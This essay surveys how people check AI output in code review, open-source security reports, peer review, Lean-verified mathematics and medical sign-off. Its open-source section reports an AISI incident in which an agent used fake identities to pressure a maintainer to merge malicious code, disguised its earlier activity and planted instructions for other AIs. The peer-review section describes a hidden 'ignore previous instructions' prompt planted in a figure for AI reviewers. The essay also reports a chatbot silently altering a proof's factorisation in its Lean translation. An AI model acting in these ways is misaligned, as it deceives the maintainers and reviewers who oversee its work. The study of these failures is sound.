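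Passing an unfair test can be a sign that a model is remembering the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A human reviewer would see a correct patch, but would be wrong to conclude from it that the model could do equally well on a problem it had never seen.

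OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then had to withdraw the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a first filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set as suspicious. AI agents investigated these under a researcher's supervision and confirmed 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task, forming their own view before they saw the AI analysis, and marked 249 as broken.

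The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that were too weak to catch incomplete work. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI believes the agents undercounted. The engineers' higher count isn't necessarily more accurate, since they could have rejected some sound tasks, but the order in which they worked at least protected them from simply agreeing with the AI.

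The best models pass 80.3% of these tasks. If the engineers are right that 34.1% are broken, at least 14% of the tasks in the benchmark must be broken ones that the models still pass, either because the tests are too weak or because the models guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

### When the pull requests double

METR's maintainers were paid by the hour and could take their time. Engineers at work have to fit reviews around their other tasks, and AI tools are giving them more to review.

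*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

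The company's total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each person had about twice as much to review. AI reviewers took on much of the work.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
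| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and the total number of changes also tripled. Applying both shares to the growth in volume since early 2025 suggests that about nine times as many changes a month now go without human review (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11). The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

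Half of all pull requests were already approved without comment before the increase. Some changes need no comment, so these approvals don't prove that reviewers didn't read the code. But reviewers probably read each pull request less carefully once their load had doubled and the median size had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

Review thinned for everyone's code, not just code written by AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and allowed for size, those labelled as AI-authored were as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

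Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor appropriate weight, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four out of five coding agents drew more comments than those from humans. They were also merged slightly faster on average, possibly because people give agents simpler tasks.

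### What a flat revert rate can show

At He and colleagues' company, the lighter review had no visible effect on quality. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. The share that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%. Developers were no more likely than usual to open a bug fix in the two weeks after merging AI-authored work.

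The merge rate is the weaker evidence because the reviewers themselves determine it. It would rise if they stopped reading and approved everything.

A revert at least depends on something that happens after the review. Suppose 5% of proposed changes are faulty and reviewers catch 40% of those. Out of 1,000 proposals, 30 faulty ones get through. If programmers later notice and undo a third of them, there are 10 reverts. If reviewers stop catching anything, all 50 faulty changes get through and programmers undo about 17. Other things being equal, the revert rate would rise by more than half, and a company with this many pull requests would notice. A flat revert rate is therefore reasonable evidence that quality didn't collapse, which is all He and colleagues claim.

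But other things may not have been equal. If AI tools reduced the share of faulty proposals from 5% to 3% in the same period, there would still be 10 reverts even if reviewers caught nothing. There would also be 10 if programmers noticed only a fifth of the 50 faults instead of a third, and they might well notice fewer once nobody has read the code. The revert rate would be the same in both cases, although the first would be good for the company and the second bad. The new AI reviewers may also have caught some of the faults that people used to catch.

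Reverts also miss faults that stay hidden. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and a confusing design gradually slows every later change without anyone undoing the original one. Even when programmers find a fault, they often fix it with another change instead of reverting. And at three times the volume of changes, the same rate of bad ones puts three times as many in the product.

The company could learn much more by paying experienced engineers to closely examine a few hundred randomly chosen merged changes, half with human review and half without. He et al. recommend that organisations take the less demanding steps of setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and keeping track of the code that nobody reads.

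### Open projects and nearly free submissions

A company can at least tell its own developers to slow down, but an open-source project receives submissions from strangers, who can now use AI to prepare them with less effort.

Suppose a project pays $500 for each genuine security flaw that someone reports. If preparing a report takes a day's work worth $200, submitting it is worthwhile only if it has at least a 40% chance of being right. If an AI system writes the report for fifty cents, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. At that rate, the project has to investigate about a thousand reports for each real flaw. This can happen whenever some people are hopeful and can't tell a real flaw from a plausible description of one, even if hardly anyone is dishonest.

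The project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, ran a bug bounty that paid for reports of security flaws. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, complained about "AI slop" in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). According to LWN, a news site about free software, he first added a form that asked people submitting reports whether they had used AI. Three or four admitted it, and then people stopped doing so. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough.

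Curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, after almost seven years. In the announcement, *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg described this as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". In a passage quoted by LWN, he wrote that the false reports took "a serious mental toll" and that disproving them sometimes took a long time. In its notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

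Penalties had failed, so curl removed the reward. Two weeks later, in his weekly letter of 12 February 2026, Stenberg reported that submissions had fallen, although some slop had already reached the new inbox.

The reports later improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer the problem. Curl had returned to HackerOne, which had hosted the bounty, but without paying rewards. The number of reports doubled, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI help. Stenberg estimated that about 15% to 16% proved to be real vulnerabilities, a return to the earlier rate.

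Better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement. Stenberg's informal poll found the same trend at many other large projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, and those projects can't all have been responding to curl's decision to end its bounty.

Better reports didn't reduce the maintainers' workload. By late May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. Stenberg was working more than ever, and his wife had become concerned about his hours. In his letter of 5 June, he counted thirteen vulnerabilities waiting to be announced with the next release, a record for the project. After confirming a report, maintainers still have to prepare a fix, a test and a public warning, whereas they can close a false report once someone has disproved it.

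Even a good AI report needs review by someone who knows the code. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg went through 45 findings from an AI scanner. Curl's team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, while three weren't bugs. The fix proposed in the last finding would have replaced correct code with code containing the vulnerability it was meant to remove. A maintainer who accepted that fix because 41 of the 45 findings were real problems would have made curl less safe.

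### Choosing whose work to review

Besides removing rewards, a project can reduce the number of pull requests by restricting newcomers. For example, it could limit each newcomer to one open pull request at a time or require an established contributor to vouch for them. Either rule makes it less useful to come back under a new name, and vouching also puts the sponsor's reputation at risk.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the strongest predictor of whether a project merged them, for both human and AI-generated work. Experienced people may submit better code, or reviewers may use a familiar name as a shortcut, and a statistical model of merge decisions can't easily separate the two explanations.

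A rule based on reputation would also turn away some good newcomers, and open-source projects depend on newcomers for their future maintainers. A good record is less informative than it used to be, because a contributor whose first ten changes came from an AI system may understand none of them and could approve a faulty eleventh without noticing the error.

Projects don't always review outsiders' code more closely. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Among these, pull requests from contributors with little or no ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for purely human work. These contributors may be using AI for small, safe tasks, but projects would be unwise to assume so.

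### An agent that put pressure on a maintainer

Most bad submissions come from careless people, but in July 2026 an AI agent tried to deceive a maintainer.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, set several models a cyber security challenge. It gave them internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse to find the limits of what they could do. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that one agent tried to solve the challenge by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve its pull request. When someone challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

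The refusal shows that the final check can work even against a determined proposer. The maintainer could say no and did, although several apparent strangers were urging approval. The agent had used fake identities to make its own opinion look like the independent opinions of several people. AISI also has better evidence than most such stories provide, because it reviewed all 122 runs of the test and would probably have found a successful attack in another run.

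However, one refusal is weak evidence of how often maintainers would refuse, because a maintainer who decided by tossing a coin would have refused half the time. Even a very high refusal rate may not be enough, since an agent can try many projects. If an agent approached fifty maintainers and each independently had a 95% chance of refusing, there would be a 92% chance that at least one accepted. A successful attack on one popular component can reach everyone who uses it.

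AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It also cautioned that the agent was working under unusual conditions and may not have understood that it was dealing with real people.

### The case for ending human review

Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, thinks relying on human vigilance is a mistake. In *The End of Code Review* (2026), he argues that AI agents can now do everything reviewers do, at lower cost. He considers having people review AI-written code a dead end, because the reviews become rubber stamps and the queue grows with every improvement in the AI. He would let agents approve most changes and reserve human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

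The strongest part of his paper is the argument that human review doesn't scale. The paper offers no new data, but the argument closely fits what happened at He and colleagues' company. Reviewers' load doubled, their written comments didn't increase, and the company kept up by letting work bypass them.

The evidence that agents are good enough to take over is much weaker. Monperrus relies mainly on SWE-bench, where the share of problems solved rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. A problem counts as solved when the tests pass, but METR's maintainers would have refused roughly half of such solutions. OpenAI also found that the benchmark's tests were often flawed and that models had seen some of the answers. Solving a problem is also a different task from finding faults in someone else's solution. On finding faults, Monperrus cites studies in which AI-written review comments were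 about as good as human ones, but a system can write good comments on the faults it finds and still miss many others.

He and colleagues have little direct evidence that people rubber-stamp AI-written code. Their source is a 2015 paper about reviews at Microsoft, published years before coding agents existed. That paper does support the more general point that reviewers are better at improving code and spreading knowledge than at catching deep errors. At He and colleagues' company, reviewers left slightly more comments on AI-authored changes than on others, though silent approvals of all kinds increased.

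Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, and proposes having several agents review each change and requiring them to agree. This helps only to the extent that the agents' errors are independent, and agents trained on much the same public code may well miss the same faults. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers reported weak tests more than twice as often as agents did, which gives some reason for concern.

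He also concedes that a hostile contributor could hide instructions in a pull request telling the reviewing agent to approve it, and that nobody has a complete defence against this. Besides pressing the maintainer, AISI's agent tried something similar by planting malicious instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them. Replacing the maintainer with an agent would have given the attacker a different target to deceive, of a kind it was already trying to exploit.

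The disagreement over routine changes depends on how many serious faults a person finds in code that has already passed the tests and an AI review, which none of these studies measured. If careful readers examined several hundred such changes and found almost no serious faults, Monperrus would be right about them, and engineers could spend their time on riskier changes. METR's results suggest that readers would have found many in code from 2025, but the maintainers in its study were checking agents' work that no AI reviewer had corrected.

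Even if the number were low, it would still be unclear who is responsible for the code. Monperrus would require a named person to approve changes where the law demands accountability. He would have people settle ethical questions, such as whether a change invades users' privacy, when they set a program's requirements and after its release. But a programmer making an ordinary change can introduce a privacy problem that nobody planned for. If no person reads that change before it takes effect, users may be the first people able to object.

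## Scientists and mathematicians judging AI-produced research

Like open-source projects, journals and conferences take submissions from anyone, and they have done so for much longer. In peer review, a few experts judge each paper, and an editor or committee uses their reports to decide whether to publish it. Authors put their names to the work and answer for its errors, so they have more to lose than someone who submits code from a new account.

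The pool of expert reviewers is small, and their judgments are noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, had two committees judge the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If each committee accepted 25 out of 100 papers, their lists would share about twelve, compared with about six if the papers were chosen at random. Acceptance is therefore some evidence of quality, but a paper rejected by one committee has a fair chance of being accepted by another.

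Reviewers don't undertake to find every error. NeurIPS tells them to examine a paper's core arguments, not to verify every line. Even errors that a quick search would expose get through. Retraction Watch reported on an audit of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, which found that about one paper in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Editors sometimes make these errors themselves. Three editors of an education journal wrote an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references were invented or wrong, and the publisher later retracted it.

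### Agents' papers and the people who knew the question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted judges who knew more than an ordinary reviewer. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so an AI agent couldn't look up the findings. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing power to write a publishable paper. Researchers who had written the human papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

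The graders rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the one on tables 1 out of 6 ("strong reject"). The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help, and the graders noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. But the agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. The tables agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both papers were also hard to read and exceeded the nine-page limit, and both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

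Two papers are a very small sample. The whole study had only five runs, including two pilots and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways. The graders had coauthored the study, had spent months on their own answers, and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Any of this could have made them harsher, but it probably doesn't explain the rejections, because AI reviewers raised many of the same objections and the conference would have rejected both papers for their length alone.

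The agents had consulted those AI reviewers while they worked. A subagent that saw only the finished PDF never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. The harsher reviews mentioned the faults that the human experts considered fatal, but listed them among many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how good these AI reviewers are. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

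### AI-written papers that reviewers accepted

Other AI-written papers have passed peer review. Sakana, the company behind a system called AI Scientist-v2, submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference, where reviewers didn't know who had written each paper. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings. People helped prepare that manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the referees.

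Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, usually with lower standards for acceptance. If a workshop accepted half of its submissions, three average papers would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. One acceptance out of three therefore shows that the system can write an ordinary workshop paper. That is still a better result than the graders saw in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

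Sakana disclosed how many papers it entered, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer could submit many papers and announce only the successes. If reviewers wrongly accept one weak paper in twenty, a developer who submits thirty weak papers has a 79% chance of getting at least one accepted.

The accepted papers may have been better than the rejected ones, or their reviewers may have been less able to spot flaws. A conference reviewer has perhaps a few hours and may not specialize in the paper's topic, while Nguyen and his colleagues had worked on their question for months. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving specialists plenty of time to review a mix of accepted AI papers and accepted human papers, without saying which were which.

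### AI-written reviews

Reviewers have also started using AI to write their reviews. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) reports that the share of ICLR reviews its detector classified as AI-generated rose every year from 2022 to 2025.

Estimates of the current share of AI-generated reviews differ widely. The company Pangram Labs estimated that about 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated, according to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), which notes that Pangram's analysis is not peer-reviewed. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared two detectors on the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers.

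| Classification | EditLens (Pangram's detector) | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Written by a person and refined with AI | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

Nobody knows the true figures, so the comparison can't show which detector is right. The detectors differ mainly in where they draw the line between AI-polished and AI-written reviews. That line matters because a reviewer who read the paper and had a chatbot tidy the English has judged the work, unlike one who pasted in the file and copied out the result. But both detectors classified only a minority of reviews as purely human.

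If a paper gets four reviews and 24% of all reviews are fully AI-generated, about two in three papers have at least one such review (1 − 0.76⁴). If the share is 5%, fewer than one in five papers do. A paper with two fully AI-generated reviews has lost half of its human reviewers, and if the same model wrote both, they may contain the same mistake.

AAAI-26, another large AI conference, gave every main-track paper one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), by the system's developers, reports that the system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to the human ones for technical accuracy. Authors can often tell whether a criticism of their own paper is fair, so their opinion is some evidence of the reviews' quality, but it is weak evidence about errors that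 both they and the AI missed. Because the AI reviews were labelled, the committee knew how many people had judged each paper.

### Hidden instructions

Authors can exploit reviewers who have AI read papers for them. Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found a preprint containing an instruction for any AI system to ignore its previous instructions and give the paper a balanced but ultimately good review. The instruction was inside a figure, in tiny type exactly the colour of the graph. *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* had published the paper, and Retraction Watch reports that the publisher has retracted it.

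An instruction hidden in a paper has no effect on a reviewer who reads the paper, but a language model can treat it as part of the request. Buterin expected people to plant similar instructions for an AI that hands out money. If three reviewers upload the same file, one hidden sentence may influence all three reviews, an advantage that a human jury would not give the author.

Conferences can use the same trick against reviewers. In July 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed a story about a conference where hidden prompts had caught AI-written peer reviews. An organiser can hide a request for an unusual phrase in each PDF and check the reviews for it. This catches only reviewers who upload the whole file and don't read the output. ICLR and ICML, another major AI conference, adopted written policies on language models for 2026, including one at ICML specifically for reviewers.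 Because the detectors' estimates differ so widely, enforcing a written rule depends on a method like this.

### Comparing AI reviews with paid human ones

The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate social science papers and publishes their evaluations, offers a better basis for comparison than conference reviews. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes a plan to have GPT-5 Pro evaluate 59 papers that already have human evaluations. The model uses the same criteria as the human evaluators, including strength of evidence and clarity. For each paper, it gives scores with a range of uncertainty, a list of key claims and a written assessment.

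Those human evaluations are public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data. Reinstein and colleagues therefore plan to repeat the comparison on papers whose evaluations haven't been published yet.

The AI's scores should be judged against how closely two human evaluators of the same paper agree. If people typically differ by 15 points out of 100, an AI system that differs from each of them by 15 agrees with them as well as they do with each other. But it could reach that level of agreement by using cues unrelated to the research. Reinstein and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which four language models judged 1,220 economics papers. The models' ratings broadly matched the rankings of the journals that had published the papers, but the models also favoured authors from elite institutions when only the names and affiliations changed.

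### What a proof checker verifies

Mathematicians have a kind of automated checker that social scientists lack. They need it because language models write wrong proofs as fluently as right ones. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems whose solutions they had never published. When they tried publicly available models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two passed expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

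Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The outcome doesn't depend on the proof's length or on how persuasive its author is.

*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the company noze, lists three things that Lean's kernel doesn't settle. First, a file may assume something as an extra axiom instead of proving it. Second, it may contain the word "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a step without proof, or rely on less thoroughly checked software for part of the work. Software can find these two kinds of problem quite easily. Third, the theorem written in Lean may not be the one the title describes, and a person has to read it to find out.

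Goldbach's conjecture, which has gone unproved for centuries, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone carelessly defined a prime as any number that isn't divisible by 2, the conjecture would be trivial to prove, since every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof, and every step would be correct.

### The written proof and the checked proof

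A correct theorem in Lean doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a school-level example. Take the claim that

*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1

A chatbot was asked to translate a wrong proof into Lean. The proof factorised an expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the result, so someone who saw only the certificate would have believed that the written proof was sound.

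They then examined OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of the input, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five and is therefore weaker. Another bound has a different form and a different proof in the code. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

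Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Because this claim is about all possible texts, it doesn't prevent a specialist from comparing one theorem with its translation, but it is a reason not to leave the comparison entirely to another AI system.

Other mathematicians build on the arguments in a paper as well as on its final theorem. If they borrow a lemma from the written version, they may be relying on something nobody has checked.

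### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Even at one week per manuscript, one specialist would need nearly fourteen years to check them all.

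Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two took from it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*.

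By late November, about 42% of the main results had been translated into Lean, Infobae reports. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or repairable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about those without Lean verification.

The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the important zeros have real part exactly 1/2. One manuscript claims that none has a real part above 7/8, and another uses a different method to prove a weaker bound of 11/12. According to kwnorton in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech said on 22 October that he believed the 11/12 manuscript was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. Dunn helped develop techniques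 used in the proof, so he is one of the few people able to judge it quickly.

Many other headline claims still lacked such a reader. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 of the families and listed proofs that its authors had not independently checked, including results on the Kakeya problem and Hilbert's tenth problem. Some manuscripts also depend on others that nobody has verified, so one mistake could again invalidate several results.

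Thezvi argues that OpenAI's own checking must have been quite good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few had turned up. This is reasonable evidence about the manuscripts experts have read closely, but much weaker evidence about the rest, some of which are very hard to read. A senior colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee tried to read one on a problem he had long found interesting and said that, as a journal referee, he would have rejected it at once, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*.

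More systematic checking has found more errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI checker that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on the Kakeya problem in four dimensions. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision, consistent with Sutherland's forecast. The eleven preprints aren't a random sample and may not all come from the October release, so they don't establish an error rate for the 722.

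AI checkers can miss real errors and can also wrongly reject results. In another case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof, and three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that broke the repaired proof. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results, it called the result a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. The model may have rejected the claim because it seemed too good to be true, as it did to many people.

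### Deciding what is new and what matters

A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but it can't determine whether the result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

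Lean verification doesn't show whether a result is important. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Reviewers like Buzzard could then have spent their limited time on meaning and importance before searching hundreds of pages for sign errors.

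OpenAI was more cautious when it later claimed that its model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. This restores a human final check, but until the committee decides, nobody else can look for errors the committee might miss.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take 197 days. The next day, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The hypothesis takes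 only a few lines to state, so people can confirm that the code proves the right theorem even though none of them can read the whole proof.

If Alpöge's theorem is correct, no zero lies beyond 7/8 or 11/12 either, so the claims in both of OpenAI's zeta manuscripts are true. Mathematicians would still have to read the manuscripts to check the arguments. They also expect to spend months working out why Alpöge's proof works.

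## Doctors, lawyers and officials who sign off AI output

A pathologist's report or a lawyer's brief usually goes out after one person has signed it, whereas hundreds of mathematicians will eventually read Alpöge's proof. Unlike a juror, the signer can't be outvoted when wrong, and has to answer for the mistake. Lawyers know exactly what they are answerable for, but *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* treats it as unresolved whether the doctor, the developer or the hospital is responsible when a doctor accepts bad AI advice.

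### Pathologists and the 25% line

Before a laboratory tests a tumour sample for mutations, a pathologist estimates what share of its cells are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing requires a share of at least 25%. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA and miss a mutation that should have determined the patient's treatment.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 people who work in pathology estimate this share in 20 images. All but three were fully qualified pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. After a two-week break, they judged the same images again, this time seeing an AI system's estimate. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI, a working model trained on breast cancer images, was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial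 errors on the rest.

The AI reduced the average error in the estimates from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of the 25% line. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted assessments, the participant switched sides to agree with the AI. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Those 38 are about 7% of all 560 assessments, but such a switch was possible only when an expert who had been right saw a wrong estimate, so the rate among those cases must be higher.

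Estimates can get closer to the truth on average while more of them fall on the wrong side of the cutoff for a decision. If the true share is 55%, lowering an estimate from 70% to 60% reduces the error but doesn't change what the laboratory does. If the true share is 20%, raising an estimate from 20% to 30% could lead the laboratory to test a sample it should have rejected.

The study also measured *anchoring*, the pull of a number that someone has already seen. Let *I* be the expert's first estimate, *A* the AI's estimate and *F* the expert's final one. The weight that the expert gives the AI is

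(*F* − *I*) ÷ (*A* − *I*)

An expert who ignores the AI gives it a weight of 0, and one who adopts its number gives it 1. A pathologist who first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30% gives it a weight of 0.5. The participants were close to this, averaging 0.51 on a version of the measure restricted to values from 0 to 1.

Giving the AI half the weight is reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates usually reduces the error. But the participants also moved towards the AI's number when it was worse than their own, though not as far as when it was better.

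The countdown made them rely on the AI more. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's number had a coefficient of 0.41 without time pressure and 0.48 with it. There were 19 harmful switches out of 280 in each condition. Those made under time pressure ended up an average of 27.8 points from the truth, compared with 19.4 for those made without it, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

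More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Participants who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a signer's confidence may not be good evidence that the check has worked.

No group repeated the task without AI. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will change some of their answers even without AI, so the AI may not have caused all 67 switches.

### Experienced and trained doctors

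An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues produced much larger effects. As the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
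|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures cover only the mammograms with wrong suggestions, which were 30% of the forty, so they look far worse than 7%. Across all forty, the gap is about 11 mammograms in every hundred for very experienced radiologists (0.30 × 36.8) and about 18 for inexperienced ones. Even these gaps overstate the harm, because the right suggestions probably improved the ratings in the middle column. Radiologists using a good product would also see far fewer wrong suggestions, though they might then be less alert to them.

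People may follow bad advice whoever gives it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment led by Susanne Gaube, in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors significantly less accurate whether or not it had the AI label. A hospital that replaced AI drafts with a junior colleague's might therefore have much the same problem.

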